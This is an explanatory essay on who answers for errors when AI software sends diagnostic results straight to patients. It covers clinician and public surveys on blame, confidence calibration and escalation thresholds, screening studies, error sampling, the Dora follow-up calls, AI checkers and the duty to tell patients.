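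When many people share responsibility, none of them may act. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who is responsible for a failure. A letter saying that five organisations share responsibility for her message would be little help to the woman, because she needs to know who will look for the other nine patients.

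### A duty to answer that needs no blame

A person can owe someone an explanation and a remedy without having done anything wrong. If your child breaks a neighbour's window while you are at work, you apologise and pay for the glass, even though no sensible neighbour would blame you. Baker could owe the woman something similar, even without having seen the message, because the duty would come from her being Baker's patient.

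This has some support among patients and health professionals. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients in focus groups wanted a clearly identifiable person to answer for decisions. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." Physicians in the same study accepted that they remain responsible, but pointed out that they don't control how the systems work. A respondent to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, thought insight, change and, where appropriate, compensation mattered more than blame. Another thought it would be unfair to blame a health professional for an AI system acting completely independently.

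Matthias also accepts that a loss can be compensated without blaming anyone. When a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and society covers the loss through taxes or insurance. A compensation fund could cover patients' losses in the same way, but a person would still have to explain to the woman what happened and find the other patients.

This view is easy to abuse. A hospital could send Baker to apologise for every false message while the managers who chose the system never meet a patient. The woman might find an apology from someone who did nothing wrong rather hollow. Baker's duty is fair if limited to what a treating doctor can do, such as arranging the CT scan and telling her what the record shows. Whoever decided that the clinic should trust a score of 99% should explain that decision to her.

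### What prescribers say: *The Clinician's Veto*

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians assign responsibility for autonomous AI concerns drugs, not diagnoses. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 136 US clinicians who can prescribe. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners.

The participants read four scenarios in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. In two of them, the agent didn't report its confidence to the clinician or escalate the case. In the other two, it did both, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why. In each pair, the AI's confidence was high in one scenario and low in the other. The participants then rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the hospital or health system, the overseeing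 clinician and the patient, each from 0 to 5.

On average, participants gave the three organisations more responsibility than the two individuals in all four scenarios. The difference was least clear when the AI had low confidence and escalated the case, so that the clinician knowingly approved a doubtful prescription. The average for individuals understates how responsible participants held the clinician, because it includes the patient, whom they rated lowest every time. The caption to the paper's chart makes an exception for the escalated cases, which suggests that clinicians alone scored about as high as the organisations there.

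The patient's low score is still striking, since the participants knew that the patient had consented to the use of AI. A clinic that asks patients to tick a box accepting automatic messages shouldn't expect its own staff to think the tick shifts any responsibility to the patients.

The scenario closest to a confident error is the one in which the AI was confident and did not escalate. Participants rated the AI's makers 0.29 points higher on a scale of 0 to 5 in that scenario than when the AI was unsure and did not escalate. LaRocco and colleagues suggest that clinicians see a confident mistake as a severe design failure. I would have expected the opposite, since an agent that prescribes despite being unsure seems worse designed than one that is confident but wrong. The difference is small, and it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

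When the AI did escalate, participants gave the clinician slightly less responsibility (0.16 points) if the AI had been confident. LaRocco and colleagues think this suggests that clinicians accept more responsibility when they know the AI is unsure and can make the decision themselves. That fits the two conditions well. Adams and Baker had no such chance with the woman's X-ray, because the software's score of 99.4% was too high to trigger escalation.

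The researchers also propose dividing responsibility by the source of the AI's uncertainty. If the medical evidence conflicts, the clinician who makes the final choice should be responsible. If the AI was trained on data from too few similar patients, the developer should be. The woman's X-ray shows how hard this could be to apply. The developer could say that the collarbone hid the tumour and no software would have found it, her lawyer could say that the training images included too few tumours like hers, and both might be partly right.

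When asked about safeguards, 67.4% of respondents said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism for escalating cases when confidence is low. They would not necessarily permit it with one, because this was the strictest answer available and anyone who opposed AI prescribing altogether had no better option. At most 5% supported letting AI issue new prescriptions or refill high-risk drugs without a clinician's approval, and only 23.5% supported it for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

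Participants also rated the safety of an agent with calibrated escalation at 3.71 out of 5 and an uncalibrated one at 2.06, where 3 meant about as safe as an agent that never escalates. So they thought badly calibrated escalation was less safe than none, perhaps because people would trust it.

No single party had majority support among the clinicians to set the threshold. In total, 59.5% chose regulators, independent clinical boards or bodies that include patients, and 5.3% chose AI companies. If whoever sets the threshold is responsible for the errors above it, most of these clinicians would move both the choice and the responsibility away from the developer, although they also gave developers much of the blame when something went wrong.

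The survey has limits beyond being about prescriptions. Most participants came from one university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect that people with negative views were more likely to respond. Clinicians also have an interest in who gets blamed, and one wrote that if providers take on liability, "they should be compensated". The questions used the word "responsibility" without separating blame from the duty to pay, so two people who gave the same score may have meant different things.

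### Whom the public blames

*From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 protocol for a study of AI in facial surgery, summarises earlier surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often named developers and institutions. Each group prefers an answer that benefits it, or at least does it no harm. Hospitals can use such findings to predict where complaints will go, and lawyers may be able to use them to predict how a jury will react, but the findings don't show that the blame is fair. If Elish is right, people will tend to blame whoever was nearest, even when someone else had more control.

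Two experiments from 2026 tested how people react to hospitals when something goes wrong. Participants in the first assigned more responsibility and were more likely to want legal action when the error involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers, Yeun Joon Kim, works.

The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. The AI either did the main task with limited oversight, produced a result for the doctor to review, or contributed to an assessment that the doctor also made independently. In the last version, participants held the hospital significantly less responsible and were less likely to complain. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration with doctors.

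Hospitals should be careful with that advice. A doctor who assesses the patient independently may prevent errors, and then the hospital deserves the credit. But people reading about a case can't tell whether the doctor spent ten minutes on it or ten seconds. A hospital that adds a doctor's name to an automatic message might get fewer complaints without preventing any errors, and the named doctor would take blame for mistakes they had little chance to catch. The experiments measured blame for the hospital, so they can't show how much would shift to the doctor.

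Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors judged a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Some heard nothing about AI, and others heard different versions of what the AI had found. According to Penn State's summary of the team's earlier work, jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the radiologist had agreed with the AI than when the two had disagreed. Jurors were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate.

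None of those radiologists was in Baker's position, because Baker never had an AI finding to agree or disagree with. The result about error rates is more relevant to Adams, and it conflicts with the philosophical argument, under which Adams is responsible for the ten false messages because Adams knew the error rate. A jury that hears the same rate may be more forgiving, perhaps because it then sees the mistake as ordinary. Both reactions make sense only if the rate is accurate. If the developer's tests showed one false message in 1,000 but the clinic's patients get one in 100, Adams accepted a smaller risk than the patients faced.

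## How often a confident diagnosis is false

Dr Adams could weigh the risk of false messages only because the developer had given an error rate. A 99.4% confidence score on an X-ray isn't an error rate, because nobody knows whether 99.4% of diagnoses with that score are right until someone compares them with what the patients turned out to have.

### How software makes a confidence score

Software that classifies images usually gives each possible answer a score, scaled so that the scores add up to 100%. If "normal" gets 99.4%, "abnormal" gets 0.6%. Training adjusts the software so that the right answer tends to get the highest score. The score for the chosen answer is often too high, according to *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025). Developers can estimate confidence in other ways, such as training several networks and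 checking how far they agree, but researchers have not agreed on which method is best.

The score on the screen may also differ from the one the software first calculated. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used software that scores three causes of breathing failure from 0 to 100. They chose a separate cut-off for each disease, then rescaled the scores so that every cut-off appeared as 50. A pneumonia score of 60 therefore means the software classifies the patient as having pneumonia, not that the patient has a 60% chance of having it.

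A developer can ask a chatbot for a diagnosis and then for a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The chatbot generates the rating as text, just as it generates the diagnosis. The developer can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, but this takes more computing.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort diagnoses into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. If software makes 1,000 diagnoses at about 90% confidence and 800 are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all groups, weighted by group size.

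Software can have a low calibration error and still be useless for choosing which cases to escalate. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every patient, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong diagnoses. Researchers therefore also measure how often the software gives a randomly chosen right diagnosis a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if it assigned scores at random.

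In *Just how sure are you?* (June 2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues measured the accuracy and stated confidence of MedGemma and Qwen2-VL, two small models that answer questions about medical images. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions. On the easiest set, Qwen2-VL was right 59% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 98% when it was right and 95% when it was wrong. On the hardest set, it was right only 20% of the time, and its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) was 79 percentage points.

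The researchers then trained both models to state more realistic confidence. MedGemma's average calibration error fell from 41.6 to 15.5 points, and Qwen2-VL's from 55.8 to 16.9. But even after the training, neither model's confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than chance on the hardest questions.

These figures come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they don't apply to the largest models or to specialised X-ray software. However, AMIE had a similar problem in the Boston clinic.

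### An example with 10,000 results

Suppose a clinic's software analyses 10,000 results a month, and 200 of the patients have the disease. It sends 7,000 results straight to patients, with an average confidence of 99%, and escalates the other 3,000. Of the 7,000 messages, 70 (1%) are wrong, so the software looks perfectly calibrated.

| Message | Sent | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No disease" | 6,900 | 40 | 0.6% |
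| "Disease" | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Total | 7,000 | 70 | 1% |

A patient told she has the disease has a 30% chance of being healthy. The average doesn't reflect this because the clinic sends 69 "no disease" messages for every message that reports the disease. "No disease" messages are easy to get right when 98% of patients are healthy. A clinic that sent one to everyone, without looking at any images, would be wrong only 2% of the time.

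Among patients who are ill, the rate of false all-clears is much higher than 0.6%. Of the 200 with the disease, 70 are correctly told that they have it, 90 have their cases escalated, and 40, or one in five, are told that they don't have it. A clinic that wants to know how safe its messages are needs both the error rate for each message and the share of ill patients whom it wrongly reassures.

Both error rates depend on who the patients are. If the clinic starts using the software on people with symptoms, 600 of the 10,000 might have the disease. If the software still wrongly clears one in five of them, 120 people a month get a false all-clear, and the error rate for "no disease" rises from 0.6% to about 1.8%. The software reads images as well as before, but its threshold was set on healthy people at check-ups and is too low for patients with a cough.

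Suppose the average confidence is still 99% but the true error rate is 3%. The clinic would send 210 wrong messages a month instead of 70, or 1,680 more a year. Its reports would still show 99% confidence, so staff could discover the problem only by checking what happened to patients.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A diagnosis can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous. A small tumour behind a bone may look just like a harmless shadow, and more training won't help the model tell them apart, although a CT scan might. A diagnosis can also be uncertain because the model has seen too few similar cases, perhaps because the disease is rare or the clinic uses a different scanner. More training on such cases would help. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

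An ambiguous image tends to get a lower confidence score, because the software learns to give middling scores when similar images in the training data sometimes showed a tumour and sometimes didn't. But the score may not drop at all for an image unlike anything in the training data. The percentages have to add up to 100% across the answers the software can give, and "unfamiliar" usually isn't one of them. If a rare tumour has none of the features that the software learned to associate with cancer, the image can score 99% for "normal", just as a healthy lung would.

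Senoglu and colleagues replaced medical images with plain black ones as an extreme test. When asked to identify a cancer, MedGemma described a solid mass that wasn't there and chose the wrong diagnosis. A simple quality check would reject a black image, but it would probably accept a clear X-ray of a disease that wasn't in the model's training data.

The researchers used the black images in training to teach the models to state less confidence when they had less information. This seems to have helped. On the easiest questions, when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, MedGemma had stated more confidence in the right one 93% of the time, compared with 74% when the researchers left out the part of the training that tied changes in confidence to changes in accuracy.

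A good average also doesn't show how accurate the software is on unfamiliar cases. Suppose that 20 of the clinic's 7,000 messages go to people with a rare form of the disease that the software always misses. All 20 get a false all-clear, but these errors add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate.

### Coverage and errors

Coverage is the share of cases that the software handles without review. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and should lower the error rate if answers with higher scores are more often correct. For every 100 of the easiest questions in the June study, the retrained MedGemma could have acted on 89 at a threshold of 3 out of 10, and about ten of those answers would have been wrong. At a threshold of 6, it could have acted on 74, and three would have been wrong.

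Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to German mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers. The system used two thresholds to classify mammograms with very low scores as normal and those with very high scores as suspicious, and left the rest to a radiologist.

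The AI was less accurate than the average radiologist when used alone on every mammogram, but combining them worked better. The table gives results from two screening sites whose images the developers had not used for training. Only the threshold for "normal" changes from row to row.

| Reader | Mammograms correctly cleared by AI alone | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
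| Radiologist alone | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI and radiologist, loosest setting | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| AI and radiologist, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| AI and radiologist, strictest setting | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

With the strictest setting, the combination caught more cancers, but radiologists had to read far more mammograms. The figures come from a simulation on old images and include only cancers that screening had already found. Cancers that both radiologists missed at the time weren't in the data, so the study couldn't test whether the AI would have missed them too.

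*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in Nature Medicine in 2023) presented Google's CoDoC. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each confidence score, and defers to the clinician only where the clinician is. In a simulation with British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

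The researchers also tried CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, with five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis. It improved only three of them. For the two most accurate products, no rule based on confidence could have made much difference, even one tuned on the same cases used to test it. Those products were much more accurate than the radiologists, so passing doubtful cases to the radiologists gained almost nothing.

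Dvijotham and colleagues also found that thresholds are unreliable when they are set on few cases. With only a handful of cancers, many thresholds look equally good, and the one a clinic picks may do worse on its next patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates to reduce this problem. A small clinic that sets its own threshold from a few months of records could easily have it.

### What happened in real screening

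Twelve German screening sites then used a version of Leibig's approach. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara's software tagged 56.7% of their mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read them all, so the study could count some of the software's confident errors.

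Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms that the software tagged normal. That is a very low error rate, about one in 5,800, and those cancers were under 2% of all the cancers found. The rate is a minimum because the count leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Some of those will appear before the women's next screening, and the researchers planned to look for them over two to three years.

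The tag itself may have made radiologists less careful. They found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged mammograms when neither radiologist used the AI viewer, and 1.3 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the gap may be due to chance or a difference between the groups.

The software's alerts were much less reliable than its normal tags. Radiologists saw a warning when they judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software scored it as highly suspicious. The 2,233 warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 warnings. The software's suspicious scores would be more accurate overall, because warnings appeared only when a radiologist had already disagreed with it. Radiologists also rejected about half the warnings, and some of those women may turn out to have cancer. The 204 diagnoses are a good reason to show such results to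 doctors, but not to send them straight to patients.

Screening with AI support detected 17.6% more cancers, after statistical adjustment, without calling more women back for tests. The researchers calculated that the increase would still have been 16.7% if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. This is the strongest evidence here for letting software clear some patients on its own, though its strength depends on how many missed cancers appear later.

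A Dutch team has since tried using a separate estimate of certainty alongside the probability of cancer. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the study, which used 41,469 old mammograms, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The AI rated its reading as certain in 38% of cases, and two radiologists read the rest. The detection rate barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women. In the cases rated certain, the AI detected 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists.

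Only one cancer that radiologists had found at screening would have been missed because of a confident but false AI result. It was an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and the first of her two radiologists had also missed it.

Clinics often choose a threshold based on the workload it produces. Vara set its thresholds so that the software would tag about 60% of mammograms as normal. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, lists another study in which researchers picked a cut-off in advance to exclude about half of the examinations. This is reasonable if somebody then checks the error rate, but a clinic that does this decides how much work to save before it knows how many patients will get a false message.

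### What clinicians do when the AI holds back

Calculations for these schemes usually assume that a clinician who receives an escalated case will perform as well as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in August 2025 with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read case descriptions based on real hospital patients with breathing failure, judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and chose treatments.

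Each clinician did three cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six included at least one prediction that was probably wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions and 134 to see a message in place of the probably wrong ones, saying that the model deferred to them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the experiment tested withholding under almost ideal conditions. A real confidence threshold would let some wrong predictions through.

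| Result for the doubtful predictions | No AI | AI shown | AI withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions undid nearly all the damage to diagnostic accuracy and some of the damage to treatment. But clinicians missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. They also missed more diagnoses, 46% compared with 39%, though that increase could be due to chance.

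Clinicians may have missed more treatments because they took the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have concentrated on the diseases the AI did predict. Clinicians who had used AI decision tools before showed almost no increase in missed treatments, so practice may help, but they were also older and more often physicians.

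In the 10,000-result example, 90 of the escalated patients have the disease. If clinicians missed 42% of them instead of 31%, about ten more patients a month would go without treatment. This estimate is rough, because the experiment used difficult hospital cases and withheld some predictions while showing others, whereas the hypothetical clinic escalates the whole X-ray, which may affect doctors differently. Even so, a clinic can't assume a case is safe just because its software passed it to a doctor.

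### What a threshold can promise

A clinic can use a threshold to keep the average error rate of a particular message below a chosen level if it has tested the software on enough patients like its own. This guarantee no longer holds if the patients or the software change. During the German study, Vara updated its product ten times, and three of those updates changed the AI models. The calibrated escalation that most clinicians in LaRocco's survey wanted would need new tests after changes like these.

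A threshold can't guarantee that any one confident diagnosis is right. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% would have sent the woman's X-ray, which scored 99.4%, to a radiologist, along with many normal X-rays. It would not have helped another patient, whose X-ray scored 99.8% despite a hidden tumour.

Jia and colleagues criticise schemes that rely mainly on confidence, and want clinics to also consider a patient's history and how serious a mistake would be. The woman's score, for example, took no account of her cough.

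## What a doctor can check when the messages are too many to read

A clinic that sends 7,000 results a month straight to patients, as in the example above, can expect about 70 of them to be wrong even if its software is well calibrated. Reading every message at two minutes each would take about 233 hours, which is more than a month's work for one full-time doctor. The clinic would also be back to reviewing every result, but after the patient had received it. Reasonable oversight has to mean checking some messages carefully and having other ways to notice errors in the rest.

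### Choosing which messages to read

A random 5% sample is 350 messages, which takes a doctor just under 12 hours to read and will contain three or four of the 70 errors. The doctor can find far more in the same time by concentrating on the kind of message that is most often wrong. In the example, 30 of the 100 messages reporting the disease were false, compared with 40 of the 6,900 all-clears. A doctor who reads all 100 reports of disease and 250 of the all-clears will see about 31 errors.

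| Messages read | Hours | False alarms found | False all-clears found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,000 | 233 | 30 | 40 |
| Random 350 | 12 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| All 100 positives, 250 negatives | 12 | 30 | 1 or 2 |
| 350 negatives | 12 | None | 2 |

Nearly all the errors found in the targeted check are false alarms. The check is no better than the random sample at finding people like the woman with the cough. To find more of them, the clinic has to use something it knows about its patients that the software doesn't. Suppose 300 of the all-clears went to people with a cough, and that group included 15 of the 40 false all-clears. If the doctor spends the 250 negative reviews on that group, those reviews will include 12 or 13 false all-clears.

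The doctor should still read some messages at random, because reading only those from coughing patients can't show whether the software is getting worse for everyone else. With a random sample of 350 messages a month, the clinic could investigate whenever it finds eight or more errors. If the true error rate stayed at 1%, it would investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. Its chance of noticing a rise in the first month would be about 40% if the rate rose to 2%, and about 80% if it rose to 3%.

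*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) suggests re-reading a random sample of the X-rays in the UK, where the law still requires a human to sign off every report. Hospitals usually check quality by auditing discrepancies in radiologists' reports, which they can't do if no radiologist has read the image. Trainees could do some of the re-reading, which would also give them practice at recognising a normal X-ray.

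All these figures unrealistically assume that the reviewer spots every error. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) compared six clinicians with an AI agent from AnsibleHealth, the company that employs most of the research team. Three of the six rated the urgency of each of 500 readings, such as blood pressure and oxygen levels, that patients had taken at home. On average, two clinicians gave the same reading the same rating 59.7% of the time. When two clinicians agreed that a reading was an emergency, the third caught it in 24 of 40 cases and the AI caught it in 39.

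If the clinic's reviewer also caught 60% of the errors, the targeted check would find 19 instead of 31. The reviewer should judge each image before seeing the software's answer, which is feasible for 350 images a month.

### False alarms and false reassurance

A false alarm leads to more tests, which usually correct the mistake, though some carry risks of their own. A false all-clear may go uncorrected until the disease has progressed.

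Which messages the clinic checks depends on how much worse it thinks a false all-clear is than a false alarm. In the example, a positive result is about 52 times as likely to be wrong as a negative one, so reading negatives is the better use of the doctor's time only if a false all-clear does at least 52 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true for a growing tumour, but it probably isn't for slow eye disease when the patient will be screened again in 12 months. Among the patients with a cough, one all-clear in 20 is false, so a false all-clear only has to do six times as much harm to justify reading the negatives instead.

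The clinic could avoid much of this choice by having a doctor read all 100 positive results before it sends them. This takes three hours and 20 minutes a month, so the clinic has little excuse for not doing it. The doctor could then spend the rest of the reading time on the all-clears.

False alarms do less damage when they go to a clinician, but large numbers of them can hide real emergencies. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) puts the share of false alerts in NHS remote monitoring at 74–99%. That range seems to come from studies of patient monitors in general, and a study of implanted devices that the paper cites found 59.7%. At either rate, most alerts are false, and staff who get mostly false alerts respond more slowly to the real ones and override more of them.

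Misro and colleagues built a program to suppress false alerts and tested it on 98 simulated ones. It suppressed 82 and passed 16 to staff. Since all 98 were false, the test couldn't show how often the program would suppress an alert about a real emergency, which is the main thing a hospital would need to know.

Software that clears X-rays has the same trade-off. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which developers set the threshold to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays. At that threshold, the software correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones, which saves much less work than a hospital might expect.

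### Dora

Sampling finds errors after patients have heard them. An ethics assessment of Dora, an AI system that phones patients, found that stopping an error as it happens can be even harder. The British company Ufonia built Dora mainly for follow-up after cataract surgery. Dora asks about symptoms such as pain and blurred vision, answers questions, and recommends whether a clinician should see the patient.

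*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) drew its assessment of Dora from four workshops. Three of its six authors worked for Ufonia, which develops Dora. It found that patients could hang up at any time, while clinicians could intervene at the start but less so once Dora had its list of patients and the calls were under way. Letting clinicians step in during a call conflicted with the system's main benefit, its ability to phone 80 patients at once. According to BBC News' *AI assistant eases NHS pressure in cataract care*, a call lasts about eight minutes. Eighty simultaneous calls would produce more than ten hours of conversation in that time.

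Kaas and colleagues worried that frontline clinicians could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for Dora's failures, because they usually had no say in whether their hospital used it. They wanted hospitals and regulators to state explicitly who was responsible for what.

Dora has grown quickly since then. By July 2025 it had carried out more than 60,000 NHS appointments, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations*. AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026), based on a talk by Ufonia engineer Jared Joselowitz, reports about 200,000 UK calls across 20 hospitals. Ufonia has contracts to reach a million patients within two years and has started working with clinics in the United States.

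*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians check calls made by Dora, a voice AI that follows up with patients after cataract surgery. In the English-language NHS version, Dora asks about a set list of symptoms, and a fixed algorithm classifies each call as a pass or a fail. A clinician then reviews a structured report and decides what happens next. Ufonia, Dora's developer, checks the quality of the conversations. A planned trial in ten other languages will use a large language model for the conversation but keep the fixed algorithm and the clinician's review.

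Reading a short report is a sensible way to deal with 80 calls, but the report is only as accurate as Dora's record of the patients' answers. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), which reports a Dutch trial, describes two patients who told Dora they had new floaters, specks in the vision that can be a sign of a damaged retina. Dora didn't register their answers and asked again, and both patients then said no. A clinician reading only the result would have seen no floaters reported. The researchers discovered the mistake because a clinician had listened to the recordings.

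### Logs, later tests and alerts

It is easy to keep a log of each message with its time, confidence score, threshold and software version, and the log is essential once someone has found an error. If a doctor discovers that the software misses tumours behind the collarbone, the clinic can look up everyone who had a similar X-ray. But a doctor can't find the first error from the log, because the woman's entry would show an all-clear at 99.4%, just like thousands of correct ones.

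To find errors, the clinic has to compare the messages with later tests. The Dutch trial could do this with Dora because every patient also had ordinary care. In the first week after surgery, Dora flagged 51 of 87 patients for a clinician's attention. Clinicians who phoned the same patients found a possible problem in only one of the 51, and in none of the patients Dora had cleared. At four weeks, 98 patients had a Dora call shortly before an eye examination. Four whom Dora had cleared needed an unexpected change in their care. Three of them had no symptoms, and the doctor could see the inflammation only through a slit lamp, an eye microscope. A human caller would probably have missed those three too.

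Outside a trial, cleared patients often don't have the later examination. The clinic learns about the ones who get worse and come back, but not about those who go to another hospital or die at home. The outcomes it does learn about can take months to arrive.

An alert for a shift in the error rate has the same problem, because the clinic can't calculate the rate until it knows which results were wrong. The clinic can watch for other changes sooner. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems after a large health care organisation put them into use. None of the systems kept performing as it had in testing, even though nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Calibration often worsened before any detectable change in how well the systems separated sick patients from healthy ones. Missing or late input data gave an early warning, whereas checks against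 outcomes had to wait for staff to record the diagnoses.

The clinic could set an alert for a rise in missing data, or for a month in which the software clears many more patients than usual. The alert would prompt staff to investigate, but it wouldn't identify which patients had received a false result. Few hospitals seem to monitor their software this systematically. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 paper on radiology software, describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, audits and incident reports.

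Someone also has to be responsible for monitoring the system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that developers and hospitals divide this work when they agree on the purchase. The monitoring would cover technical measures, such as calibration and software updates, and clinical ones, such as late diagnoses and false negatives.

Patients can also report errors, and may catch some before an audit does. But they are much more likely to report a false alarm, because a specialist will have told them the result was wrong. A patient with a false all-clear has no reason to complain until she becomes ill. Nash and colleagues consider incident reports insufficient on their own, since people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. Satisfaction surveys are no substitute. Ufonia has collected more than 110,000 patient responses, according to AI Engineer, but a patient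 with symptomless inflammation could be happy with a call that missed it.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI can read all 7,000 messages. AnsibleHealth's agent costs about $0.34 per reading, so checking a month's messages at that price would cost about $2,400. This is only a rough estimate because the agent does a different job, but it is clearly much less than 233 hours of a doctor's time would cost.

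Such a checker's accuracy is less impressive. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested one at Stanford on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The checker first decided whether a draft contained an error, then classified any error using a list of 59 types. One version also used up to five similar past messages, with the replies clinicians had sent.

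A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57. The checker flagged 43 drafts without the past replies and 36 with them. But with the past replies, it correctly identified 58% of the individual errors the physician had found, compared with 29% without them, so it still missed about four in ten. The share of faulty drafts in this sample isn't typical, because the researchers deliberately included many that the checker had flagged.

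Clinicians were supposed to edit these drafts before sending them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly all the drafts needed editing in real trials of such tools. A checker that replaced the clinician would have to catch everything clinicians now correct.

Ufonia reports much better results for a checker that looks for hazards in simulated calls, such as Dora ignoring a patient's sudden loss of vision. *MATRIX* (2025), the paper that introduced the checker, argues that most tests of medical chatbots measure correctness and neglect safety. The checker caught 99.9% of the hazards in a test of 240 artificial conversations, 160 of them deliberately hazardous. Its F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false flags, was 0.96. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 13 of the 80 safe conversations. At that rate, it would flag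 more than 1,100 of the clinic's correct messages every month, and a doctor would need over 30 hours to read them.

Real errors are also rarer and subtler than the ones in such a test, and a second program may miss the same hidden tumour as the first. The checker is probably best used to help choose which messages the doctor reads. The doctor should still read some of the messages it passed, to find out what it misses.

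### Telling the patient

When a check finds a false result, someone has to tell the patient. The clinic has the main duty to notice errors, because it holds the messages and can compare them with later results. If one clinic reports a dangerous miss, the developer should warn every clinic that uses the software.

In England, a statutory duty of candour requires the organisation providing care to tell a patient about any incident that reaches a set level of harm, as soon as reasonably practicable after learning of it. The organisation must also apologise, explain what it knows and what it will investigate, and follow up in writing. The duty applies even when no one is at fault, so a hospital can't avoid it by pointing out that the software performed as promised. Doctors and nurses have a separate professional duty to be open with patients when something goes wrong, which also covers less serious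 harm and distress. In the United States, under the AMA's code of ethics, physicians should disclose errors, but legal duties vary by state.

A missed tumour would normally reach the English threshold if the delay had made treatment harder. A false alarm that a specialist clears up within a week usually wouldn't, though the professional duty would still apply. The statutory duty to tell patients starts when the organisation learns of the error, so a clinic that never checks its automatic messages will have to tell fewer patients.

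Someone who can book a CT scan should phone the woman with the cough on the day the clinic discovers the mistake. Her own doctor is the best person to make the call, but the clinic has to make sure it happens. Another automatic message would be a poor correction, since she might not read it or know which message to believe. Someone wrongly told they have a disease should hear just as quickly, so that they aren't left afraid for longer than necessary.

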